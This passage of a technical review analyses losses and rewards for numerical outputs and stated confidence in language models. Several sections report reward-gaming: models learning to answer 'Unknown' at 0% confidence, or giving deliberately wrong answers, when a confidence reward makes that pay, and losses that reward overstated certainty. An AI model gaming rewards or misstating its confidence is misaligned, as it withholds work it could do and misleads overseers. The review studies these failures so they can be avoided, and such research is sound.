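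Chung and colleagues fine-tuned Phi3V, a model that takes images and text, to write the coordinates of a box around a described object. Their method raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points over cross-entropy on eight test sets. Zausinger and colleagues tried a related method, with bell-shaped soft labels and no one-hot label, on a smaller arithmetic task. Accuracy was 34% with cross-entropy, 42% with soft labels, 43% with their own Wasserstein loss and 48% with the two combined.

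### Penalties that sharpen

Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, object that losses on single digits miss the size of the whole number. If the correct answer is 0.98, then 1.98 matches three of its four tokens and 1.01 matches only the decimal point, although 1.01 is much closer. Their numerical token integrity loss drops cross-entropy for numbers and uses

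$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (1+\sigma)^{n-i-1}\,EMD_i + \alpha\,\frac{|X-Y|}{\max(X,Y)} + \beta \log\frac{\max(X,Y)}{\min(X,Y)},$$

where $EMD_i$ is the earth mover's distance for digit $i$, $Y$ is the correct number and $X$ is the number formed by the most probable digits. The first term rewards certainty, and the other two depend only on the top digits, so nothing in the loss rewards an honest spread. If a developer adds it to cross-entropy, the weight on each digit takes the place of $\lambda$ in the formula above. The distortion is then largest for the first digit, where an error is most expensive.

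The largest gains came in reading clocks from pictures. Yi-VL, a 6-billion-parameter model, went from 76% to 87% correct, and its average error fell from 57 minutes to 27. The gains on arithmetic were at most 2.6 points, and LLaMA-3 didn't improve. Fei and colleagues also show that the predicted distributions became more concentrated around the correct value, which they count as a benefit.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, criticise both earlier approaches. They find that the number token loss makes digit distributions too sharp and DIST² makes them too flat, which agrees with the two formulas for the optimal report. They also doubt that distance is the right guide, because digits in dates and addresses aren't quantities, and the models' internal representations of the digits barely follow numerical order. Their digit entropy loss has no distance in it:

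$$-\log p_y + \alpha \sum_j p_j \bigl[-y_j \log s_j - (1-y_j)\log(1-s_j)\bigr].$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 otherwise, and $s_j = 1/(1+e^{-z_j})$ converts each digit's score $z_j$ into a separate yes-or-no probability.

The added term is a poor loss by itself. If the model gives a wrong digit a score of −10 and every other digit −20, the penalty is only about 0.001, even though the model is almost certain of the wrong digit. Adding cross-entropy prevents this, but the combined loss is still improper. If the correct digit is 3 with probability 0.7 and 8 otherwise, then with $\alpha = 1$ the optimal report gives 3 a probability of about 0.74. Zheng and colleagues intend this sharpening because they regard near-certain digits as a condition for reliable use. They report higher accuracy and smaller numerical errors than with the earlier losses, across four language models and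 seven sets of maths problems.

### A kernel score for digits

*Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* describes the one penalty in the table that is strictly proper by itself. Let $r$ be the report minus the one-hot label. The penalty is

$$r^\top (K + \alpha L)\,r, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-(i-j)^2/8},$$

where $L$ is the Laplacian of a graph that links every pair of digits with weight $K_{ij}$. The paper adds three times this penalty to cross-entropy.

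It shows that the kernel part is zero only when the report equals the one-hot label, which covers only certain cases. But the honest report is the only optimal one for every $q$, because the penalty is a kernel score and $K$ is positive definite.

The $L$ term, which the paper adds to smooth the errors across neighbouring digits, also strengthens the incentive to report uncertainty honestly. With $K$ alone, confusing the split case with the flat case on the digits 4, 5 and 6 raises the expected penalty by only 0.004. With $L$ included, the increase is 0.10. Under $K$ alone, the penalty for a confident error also levels off quickly with distance. It is 0.24 for an error of one digit, 1.91 for five and 2.00 for nine.

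For models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the paper reports higher exact-match accuracy on school maths problems than with cross-entropy. It also reports gains on clocks and charts.

### 199 and 200

An expected-distance penalty applied digit by digit can misrank errors in the whole number. Suppose the correct answer is 200 and the model gives it 90%. If the other 10% is on 199, then 10% of the first digit's probability is on "1", and the penalty is 0.1. If the 10% is on 100, the penalty is also 0.1. If it is on 209, the first two digits are right but the last is off by nine, so the penalty is 0.9. The penalty is therefore the same for an error of 1 as for an error of 100, and nine times larger for an error of 9. Weighting the digits by place value would fix the comparison with 209, but 199 and 100 would still receive equal penalties.

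The distribution over whole numbers therefore depends on where the digit boundaries fall. Take a model that knows the answer to within one, with three equally likely values, and let $\lambda = 1$:

| Possible answers | Optimal report |
|---|---|
| 124, 125, 126 | (0.29, 0.41, 0.29) |
| 199, 200, 201 | (0.27, 0.37, 0.37) |

In the first row, only the last digit is uncertain, and the report is the same as in the flat case. In the second, the model's belief gives a one-third probability that the first digit is 1, and the penalty shifts reported probability towards 2, the more likely first digit. The two numbers that start with 2 share the gain equally.

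The problem is worse when the possible answers have different numbers of digits. If the answer is 100 with probability 0.9 and 99 with probability 0.1, the possible first digits are 1 and 9, which are eight apart. At the default $\lambda$ of 0.3, the optimal report gives 99 a probability of only 3.5%. With a penalty on the distance between the numbers themselves, it would give 99 a probability of 8.2%.

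Zausinger and colleagues acknowledge that their loss ignores place value, but this didn't hurt accuracy near place-value boundaries in their tests. Exact matches rose from 20% to 29% on school maths problems whose answer ended in 9, and from 21% to 26% on those whose answer was a power of ten.

The whole-number terms of Fei and colleagues don't fully avoid the problem either. Suppose the correct answer is 200 and the model's top answer is 199, but its top answer given a first digit of 2 is 200. In ordinary training, the model predicts each digit from the correct earlier digits, so its top predictions are "1", then "0" and "0" after the correct "2". Those digits form 100, so the loss measures an error of 100 when the model's own answer would be off by 1.

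Yan and colleagues avoid this by applying the ranked probability score to whole numbers, with each possible number as a grade. They write numbers with a fixed width, so 999 becomes 0999 and sits next to 1000 even though every digit differs. The score requires the probability that the number is at or below a threshold, which can be calculated using only the model's distribution for each digit given the threshold's earlier digits. For a threshold of 237, it is the probability that the first digit is below 2, plus the probability that the first digit is 2 and the second is below 3, plus the probability that the first two digits are 23 and the third is 7 or less. The model can compute all of these in one pass, and Yan and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is strictly proper.

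Training on the score didn't produce better scores than training with cross-entropy. On a synthetic task with a known true distribution, the average score on new cases was 0.2165 after training with cross-entropy and 0.2197 after training on the score (lower is better). Noise may explain the gap, since training on the score checked only 2 of the 9,999 thresholds each time it used an example. Still, the result suggests that a developer who wants good distributions over numbers loses little by keeping plain cross-entropy.

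### Rewards for sampled numbers

Reinforcement learning also scores the whole number. The model writes a complete answer, receives a reward based on how close it is to the true value, and becomes more likely to write answers that earned high rewards. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the negative squared error as the reward. If the true value is 100, an answer of 101 earns a higher reward than an answer of 200, although each has one wrong digit.

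The expected reward is an average over the answers the model might write, so it is linear in their probabilities. The best policy therefore always gives the same answer. With squared error, that answer is the number nearest the mean. If a program is equally likely to take 100 or 300 milliseconds, the best policy is to write 200 every time. With absolute error, the best answer is the median. In both cases, the model's probabilities contain no other information about its uncertainty.

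Some versions of reinforcement learning add an entropy bonus, which stops the collapse. Chung and colleagues recall that the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is the answer's expected reward and $\tau$ is the size of the bonus. These probabilities depend on the rewards and $\tau$, so they need not match how often each answer is correct. In the split case with plain distances, all three answers have the same expected reward, so the policy gives each a probability of 1/3, including the one that is never correct.

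Chen and colleagues started from models trained with cross-entropy and tested the method on 100 datasets of tabular data. They drew 128 answers for each case and averaged them:

| Further training | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Number token loss, Wasserstein form | 0.531 |
| DIST² | 0.581 |
| Reward for closeness (ReMax algorithm) | 0.515 |

The rewarded model's output entropy fell by more than half. It did better than the original model when each gave a single answer. But when each gave several answers and only the one closest to the truth counted, the original model overtook it as the number of answers grew, because the rewarded model's answers no longer varied much.

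Chen and colleagues also found that the rewarded model's distribution had a lower Wasserstein distance to the correct number, and they interpreted this as a better approximation of the truth. When there is a single correct number, however, that distance is again the linear loss, which a model can lower by becoming overconfident. They acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the paper, writing that over-sharpening "leads to uncalibrated prediction" and calling for methods that avoid it.

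### Who measured the probabilities

None of the main experiments with these added losses tested calibration. They measured accuracy, error size or task success. The experiments with rewards measured the same things, along with entropy and the Wasserstein distance. A model can improve on all of these measures while its probabilities get worse.

The most direct evidence comes from forecasting. In *Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss*, Chernov (2024) used a model that divides the range of possible values into 4,094 bins and treats each bin as one token, so no value is split into digits. Chernov fine-tuned the model on 22 datasets, once with cross-entropy and once with the expected distance as the loss.

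The expected distance gave better median forecasts on 19 of the 22 datasets. On 18 of them it gave a worse quantile loss, which scores nine points across the predicted distribution. On M5, for example, the scaled error of the median improved from 0.925 to 0.900, while the quantile loss rose from 0.582 to 0.698. Chernov attributes this to sharper forecasts, which a linear loss encourages. The number token loss keeps cross-entropy and uses a small $\lambda$, so its effect on the probabilities should be much milder, but none of these papers measures it.

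## Confidence that a language model states in words

When a language model writes "moderate, 70% confident", its uncertainty can be measured in three places. The first is the number in the text. The second is the set of probabilities the model gave to the tokens it could have written there, such as "70", "80" or "95". The third is the distribution over answers, meaning how often the model would write "mild", "moderate" or "severe" if asked the same question many times. A loss can make one of these honest and leave the others uninformative, so anyone judging a loss has to check which of them it scores.

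### Scoring the number

Let $c$ be the stated confidence, $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ be the true chance that it is right. An honest model writes $c = q$.

The obvious penalty for a stated confidence $c$ is the absolute error, $|c - y|$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the linear loss from the earlier sections. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right, the expected penalty is $q(1-c) + (1-q)c$. For $q = 0.7$ this is $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$, so the model does best by claiming certainty. The squared error has an expected value of $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at the honest report, $c = 0.7$. The expected penalty is then 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty.

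Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a recently proposed reward uses an absolute difference and is not proper. That reward compares the stated confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy, which may reduce the problem. If the target is the share of right answers among eight attempts at a question, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the median of that share. When the true chance of a right answer is 70%, the median is 75%, which is close, but when the true chance is 5%, the median is zero.

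### Training on correctness alone

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence doesn't affect this reward, so the model has no incentive to state one number rather than another.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how training on correctness affects a model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. This training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked the model for its confidence, its ECE and squared error were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that wrote "100%" after every answer would get the same figures,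 because 37% of its answers would be wrong.

Correctness-only training improved calibration on HotpotQA, where the ECE fell from 0.53, presumably because the model answered correctly more often. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration worsened, with the ECE rising from 0.40 to 0.46.

The probabilities of the answer tokens were about as overconfident as the stated numbers. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens are predictable by the time it writes them. Lee and Lee (2026) made the same comparison in *RL-ARC* after correctness-only training on maths problems. The table also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

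| Model and test | ECE, stated | ECE, tokens | AUROC, stated | AUROC, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| The same model, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| The same model, other subjects | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
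| The same model, other subjects | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

On questions like those used in training, the token probabilities still carried information about which answers were wrong, while the stated numbers carried less or none. For such questions, an overseer with access to both should rank answers by the token probabilities, but should not treat them as literal chances of being right. In Lee and Lee's tests on other subjects, neither was very useful.

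### A reward for correctness and honesty

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model write an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence. The reward is

$$y - (c - y)^2.$$

A right answer stated at 70% earns 0.91, and a wrong one loses 0.49. Averaging over the two outcomes gives an expected reward of

$$q^2 - (c-q)^2.$$

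Damani and colleagues' theorem has two parts. First, for any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of $q$, the probability that the answer is right. Second, the expected reward is then $q^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs the correctness term. Without it, the expected reward for an honest confidence is $-q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be wrong, so the model could get a perfect score by giving every question an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

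The developer's choice of proper loss also matters. With the logarithmic loss, the expected reward for stating an honest confidence is $q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the answer's chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance this is −0.07, so the model does better by answering "banana" with 0% confidence, which earns 0. Below a chance of about 27%, the expected reward rises as the answer becomes less likely to be right.

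Damani and colleagues give the general condition that, at any stated confidence $c$, the confidence loss for a right answer may exceed the loss for a wrong one by at most the reward for correctness. Under the squared error, the excess is $(1-c)^2 - c^2 = 1 - 2c$, which is never more than 1. Under the logarithmic loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$, which grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero. Both losses are strictly proper and either would work for training confidence in fixed answers, so the difference matters only because the model also chooses the answer.

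In the HotpotQA experiment, correctness-only training gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0%, while RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%. For models trained on maths, RLCR reduced the ECE on maths problems from 0.26 to 0.10. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA also did better on the six other datasets, but its ECE there was still 0.21, so a user shouldn't assume its stated confidence is accurate on unfamiliar questions.

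Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA only fell to 0.34. A second model trained to judge whether the first one's answers are right came close to matching RLCR's calibration, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. But it was worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong on the other datasets (an AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68), and it requires running two large models.

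RLCR does not reward a model for conveying its full distribution over answers. The best policy always gives the most probable answer, much as closeness rewards make a model always write the same number. For the patient with true distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the best output is "mild, 60%", which omits the 10% risk of severe disease.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the "banana" problem when the payment for a right answer can also depend on the stated confidence. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. An honest confidence is optimal only if

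$$c\,f'(c) + (1-c)\,g'(c) = 0$$

at every $c$. They also require that $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as the confidence increases. As the chance of being right grows, an honest model's expected reward then changes at the rate $f(c) - g(c)$. This gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a developer only has to check that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there.

RLCR just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at $c = 0$. If the developer doubles the weight of the squared error, a right answer stated at 0% earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. A model that honestly states its chance $q$ of being right then has an expected reward of $q(2q-1)$, which is negative when $q$ is between 0 and 50%. In that range, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

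Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with several such rewards. The table gives its accuracy on the easiest third of their DeepMath comparison (DeepMath is a set of hard maths problems), on HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and on ordinary HotpotQA.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, easy | HotpotQA with gaps, hard | HotpotQA |
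|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | never | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 50% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic loss | 65% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Squared error only | always | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the questions with gaps, doubling the penalty made the model lose about a sixth of its right answers in the easy group and more than half in the hard group, as the theory predicts. Some of the models had learned to write "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A developer who tested only on ordinary HotpotQA would have noticed almost nothing.

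The incentive to give up doesn't fully explain the collapse on DeepMath, because even with the doubled penalty, a model gets a higher reward by answering the questions it will probably get right. Perhaps giving up is easy to learn early in training, and a model that always gives up gets no feedback on which questions it could solve. With a small logarithmic term, weighted at 0.19, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. At that weight, giving up yields a higher reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

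Strictly proper rewards that pass the check can still lead to different results. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. When the true chance is 70%, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas under RLCR either one lowers it by 0.04. Across most of their models and datasets, rewards that penalized overstatement more produced less overconfident models, but the harshest one also lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%.

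### A second number for the reasoning

In Lee and Lee's RL-ARC, the model states two confidences, $c$ for the answer and $r$ for the reasoning behind it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus $0.4(c-r)^2$ if the answer is right, or minus $0.15\,r^2$ if it is wrong. This is meant to make the model state high confidence in an answer only if its confidence in the reasoning is also high.

The extra terms make the reward slightly improper. Setting the derivatives of the expected reward to zero gives

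$$c = q - 0.15\,(1-q)\,r.$$

When the true chance is 70%, the best numbers to state are about 67% for the answer and 58% for the reasoning. The understatement for the answer never exceeds three percentage points, and anyone who knows the weights can correct for it. With either extra term alone, $c = q$ would still be optimal. But with only the penalty on wrong answers, the best $r$ is always zero, so $r$ would carry no information.

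Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18 on maths problems and 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 with RLCR. Accuracy was also one to two points higher with RL-ARC. But on the other subjects both methods had an AUROC of 0.54, so the model's stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A control experiment by Lee and Lee supports the same point. They shuffled RL-ARC's confidences at random among the questions, which removes any link between a confidence and its answer. On the other subjects the ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below RLCR's and well below the 0.50 of correctness-only training. Lee and Lee correctly conclude that lower overall confidence can't explain the whole gain, but it seems to explain most of it. The stronger Qwen3-8B did better, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the other subjects against 0.66 for RLCR.

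### An honest number from certain tokens

Reinforcement learning scores the numbers that a model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use the probabilities of all the confidence tokens at once. If $t_i$ is the probability that the model writes "$i$%", their tokenized Brier score is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} t_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This loss is the average squared error of a number drawn from the model's own token probabilities. It is linear in those probabilities, so it is minimized by putting all the probability on one token. That token is the one whose number is nearest the true chance, where the expected squared error is lowest. Li and colleagues prove this and call a loss with this optimum "a proper scoring rule for verbalized confidence".

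The formula is the same as the transport loss with squared distances, where the label is the token "100" for a right answer and "0" for a wrong one. That loss was harmful in disease grading because it pushed the model towards certainty in the grade nearest the mean. When the model states its confidence, the mean is the chance that its answer is right, which is the number it should write.

The table compares three losses on the confidence tokens for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right, assuming the model writes the most probable token.

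| Loss on the confidence tokens | Number written | Token probabilities at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenized Brier score | 70% | all on "70" |
| The same with absolute errors | 100% | all on "100" |
| Cross-entropy with "100" or "0" as the label | 100% | 70% on "100", 30% on "0" |

Training with cross-entropy makes the token probabilities honest but the written number wrong. The tokenized Brier score makes the written number honest, which is what a user who sees only the text needs. But an overseer who reads the output layer after such training will find a probability near 1 on the token "70", which doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. The same applies to RLCR, because its expected reward is also linear in the probability of writing each number.

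Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on five datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. On HotpotQA, Qwen's ECE was still 0.42, although the same loss brought Ministral's down to 0.10. One possible cause of Qwen's high ECE is that linear losses give a weak gradient when a model is confidently wrong.

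The trained Llama's stated confidence had a much lower ECE than a logit-level measure from the base model, the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true (0.11 against 0.34). The two measures ranked answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.674 for stated confidence and 0.669 for the probability. Because the probability came from the base model, this comparison doesn't show how training affected token probabilities. An overseer who relies on them should measure them again after any training of this kind.

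### When close answers earn partial credit

So far an answer has been either right or wrong. For disease grades or numbers, a developer may want to give some credit for being close. Let $s$ be that credit, between 0 and 1, and replace $y$ with $s$ in the RLCR reward:

$$s - (c - s)^2.$$

Suppose the exact grade earns a credit of 1, a neighbouring grade earns 1/2, and a grade two steps away earns 0. The best confidence to state for a given answer is then its expected credit, which can be far from the chance that the answer is right.

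| True distribution | Best output | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | "mild, 75%" | 60% |
| Flat case | "moderate, 67%" | 33% |
| Split case | "moderate, 50%" | 0% |

A doctor who reads "moderate, 67%" will think that the patient probably has moderate disease, when the chance is one in three. A hospital system that accepts any answer above 60% will accept this one. In the split case, the model states 50% for a grade that is never correct. A calibration check may also miss the problem, because the model looks perfectly calibrated if the developer counts partial credit when measuring accuracy.

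The reward also distorts the choice of answer. Damani and colleagues' theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, so it does not cover partial credit. With partial credit, the expected reward at the best confidence is the mean of the credit minus its variance, so the model gains by choosing answers with predictable credit. For a patient with true distribution (0.6, 0, 0.4), answering "mild" has an expected credit of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, for an expected reward of 0.36. Answering "moderate" always earns a credit of 0.5, for a reward of 0.5. The reward therefore favours "moderate", even though it is never correct and has a lower expected credit.

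Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. A simple precaution is to tie each stated number to a named event, such as "exactly this grade" or "within one grade", so that readers don't confuse them. In the flat case, the model would then answer "moderate" and report 33% for the exact grade and 100% for within one grade.

Scoring the confidence against exact correctness isn't enough if the answer earns partial credit in the same reward. For the patient with (0.6, 0, 0.4), "moderate, 0%" would earn 0.5 and "mild, 60%" would earn 0.36. The stated confidence is honest in both cases, but the reward is higher for the answer that can't be right. A developer can avoid this by choosing the answers first and holding them fixed while training the confidence, as ConfTuner's loss allows.

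### Stating a whole distribution

A single answer with a single confidence leaves out the alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write several different answers with a confidence for each. With $K$ answers, the reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct. Each confidence has its own squared error, so the best one to state is the chance that this particular answer is correct. The best answers to list are the $K$ most probable ones. The patient's report could then read "mild 60%, moderate 30%, severe 10%", which includes the risk that RLCR leaves out.

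Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per question. On DDXPlus, a dataset of patients with lists of plausible diagnoses, the expected calibration error (ECE) for the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for single-answer RLCR and 0.34 for single-answer training on correctness. However, the first answer was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for single-answer RLCR.

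These confidences are also easy to misread. In one sample output, the model gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. DDXPlus counts an answer as correct if it is on the patient's reference list, so an honest 40% is the chance that tuberculosis is on that list, not the chance that the patient has it.

On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the method did worse than single-answer RLCR, with an ECE of 0.31 against 0.13 for the first answer. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three in fewer than 30% of cases. The reward doesn't encourage this, and Puri and colleagues attribute it to behavior that the model learned in earlier training and didn't explore enough to unlearn. Adding a "none of these" entry might help, because the confidences could then honestly add up to 100%.

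The reward ignores distance, but a developer could replace its squared errors with the ranked probability score (RPS) when the answers are ordered grades. If the model writes a probability for every grade and the reward is minus the RPS, only the honest distribution has the highest expected reward. The incentive to report rare outcomes honestly is again weak. Suppose the model changes the patient's honest report to (0.6, 0.38, 0.02). The altered report earns about 0.01 more than the honest one in the 90% of cases that aren't severe, and 0.15 less in the remaining 10%. The honest report earns more on average, but a model that has seen few severe cases may learn to give the altered one.

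In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) use the RPS for a related task, but as an ordinary training loss rather than a reward. Their small model sorts court communications and rates matters such as urgency on an ordered scale. It writes no text, so its probabilities come directly from the output layer. They train it on the sum of the RPS and cross-entropy. Honest reports remain optimal under this combined loss, and cross-entropy supplies the stronger gradient. They leave open whether the RPS improves the results.

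Antunes and colleagues also describe a reward that keeps the distribution over answers honest. The model samples an answer from its own distribution and receives 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it had given that answer. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the Brier score's update. With this reward, a model facing the patient would learn to keep answering "severe" 10% of the time, whereas training on correctness alone would teach it to answer "mild" every time. They recommend the reward only when the developer learns whether the sampled answer was right but not what the right answer was. If the right answer is known, training directly on the Brier score has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise.

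## Checking what a trained network reports

Under a strictly proper loss, the honest report has the lowest expected loss. A trained network may still report something else, because training minimises the average loss on a limited set of labels, with a particular network and optimiser. Conversely, a network trained on an improper loss may stop so far short of that loss's optimum that its probabilities look reasonable. Judging what a network reports therefore requires checking the network itself as well as its loss.

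### What has to go right

The first requirement is enough data. Suppose a clinic has labels for 20 patients whose true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). There is a 12% chance that none of the 20 has severe disease. If so, the report with the lowest average loss under any strictly proper loss gives severe disease zero probability.

Overfitting makes this much worse. A network that can tell all its training scans apart can bring cross-entropy, the Brier score or the RPS close to zero by reporting each training patient's label with near certainty. Its reports on new patients are then badly overconfident.

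The network also has to be able to express the true distribution. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) simulate a yes-or-no event with a known probability and fit a logistic regression, whose output can only rise or only fall with the input $x$. In their most extreme case, the true probability is $(1-2x)^2$, which is 1 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ but 0 at $x=1/2$. The best-fitting regression reports 1/3 for every input. These reports are perfectly calibrated, since the event happens a third of the time, but they don't show which inputs make the event more likely.

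Some networks for ordered classes have a similar limit because they can output only distributions with a single peak. *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (Yamasaki, 2025) reviews these designs and proposes looser ones. If a network restricted to a single peak trains on cross-entropy, its best report in the split case is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) or (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Either way, it gives a quarter of its probability to "moderate", which is never correct, even though the loss is strictly proper.

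Finally, the optimiser has to get close to the optimum. When Yamasaki trained networks on 25 examples and stopped when they did best on held-out cases, the networks' reports were usually too spread out. The same loss can therefore produce underconfidence or overconfidence, depending on when training stops.

Comparing the reports on training cases with those on new cases helps to tell these failures apart.

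| Cause | Training cases | New cases | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | well calibrated | overconfident | shrinks the error |
| Network can't express the true distribution | wrong within groups, perhaps right on average | the same | little |
| Training stopped short | wrong, with the loss still falling | about the same | little without longer training |
| Improper loss | shifted towards its optimal report | the same | makes the shift clearer |

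A network doesn't have to reach the optimum to be calibrated. For yes-or-no predictions, *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) proves that a network is calibrated if and only if no simple, gradual adjustment of its reported probabilities would noticeably reduce a proper loss on new data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link to more than two classes. This condition helps explain why older image classifiers were so overconfident. They fitted small datasets perfectly, so a low training loss didn't guarantee a low test loss. Models trained on massive datasets have nearly the same loss on training and test data. Severity grading models are usually more like the older classifiers, with a few thousand labels at most.

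### Seven predictors on 23 datasets

Haas and Hüllermeier made the most direct comparison of trained models. They used 23 public tabular datasets with ordered labels, such as wine ratings and grades of heart disease. Each dataset has 74 to 4,898 cases and 3 to 10 classes. For each predictor, they averaged the probabilities from ten trained versions, and they tested on held-out tenths of each dataset.

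Four of the seven predictors used cross-entropy. One was a small neural network with three hidden layers, and the other three were boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The remaining three predictors used losses that account for order: boosted trees with soft labels, a network with the "squared EMD" loss and a network with the quadratic weighted kappa loss. Their squared EMD is the RPS, as they acknowledge in their appendix.

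| Predictor | Accuracy | RPS | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, cross-entropy | 0.628 | 0.387 | 1.400 | 0.541 | 0.067 |
| Network, squared EMD (RPS) | 0.635 | 0.335 | 0.892 | 0.467 | 0.017 |
| Network, kappa loss | 0.595 | 0.409 | 1.250 | 0.568 | 0.070 |
| Trees (CatBoost), cross-entropy | 0.639 | 0.345 | 0.982 | 0.490 | 0.048 |
| Trees (XGBoost), cross-entropy | 0.637 | 0.353 | 1.050 | 0.503 | 0.054 |
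| Trees (LightGBM), cross-entropy | 0.621 | 0.368 | 0.991 | 0.488 | 0.040 |
| Trees (LightGBM), soft labels | 0.625 | 0.353 | 0.964 | 0.493 | 0.045 |

The network trained on the RPS had about a quarter of the calibration error of the network trained on cross-entropy. It also had much lower cross-entropy on new cases, 0.892 against 1.400, even though the other network was trained on that loss. Giving every class the same probability would score about 1.72 on average, so the cross-entropy network's score was closer to that of a uniform guess than to the RPS network's. With unlimited data and successful training, no network of the same design could have lower cross-entropy than the one trained on it, so the most likely explanation is overfitting.

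The kappa loss is lowest when the network is certain of one grade. A network that was certain of every answer and right 59.5% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.81, but the measured score was 0.568. Either the individual networks stopped well short of certainty, or they were certain of different grades and averaging ten of them hid this. A user who looked only at the calibration error would conclude that the kappa loss was about as good as cross-entropy.

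The reported calibration error of 0.017 seems too low. With the usual ten bins for the top class, sampling noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an error of roughly 0.04 on datasets of these sizes, so the figure probably comes from a version of the measure that gives lower values. The ranking is more credible, because the RPS network also has the best Brier score, RPS and cross-entropy.

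### Well calibrated, but worse at flagging errors

Haas and Hüllermeier nevertheless recommend cross-entropy when uncertainty matters, because of a second test. They passed each predictor's cases to an expert who is always right, starting with the cases the predictor was least certain about, and measured how quickly the remaining errors fell. They scaled the result so that passing on cases at random scores 0 and passing on every wrong answer before any right one scores 1.

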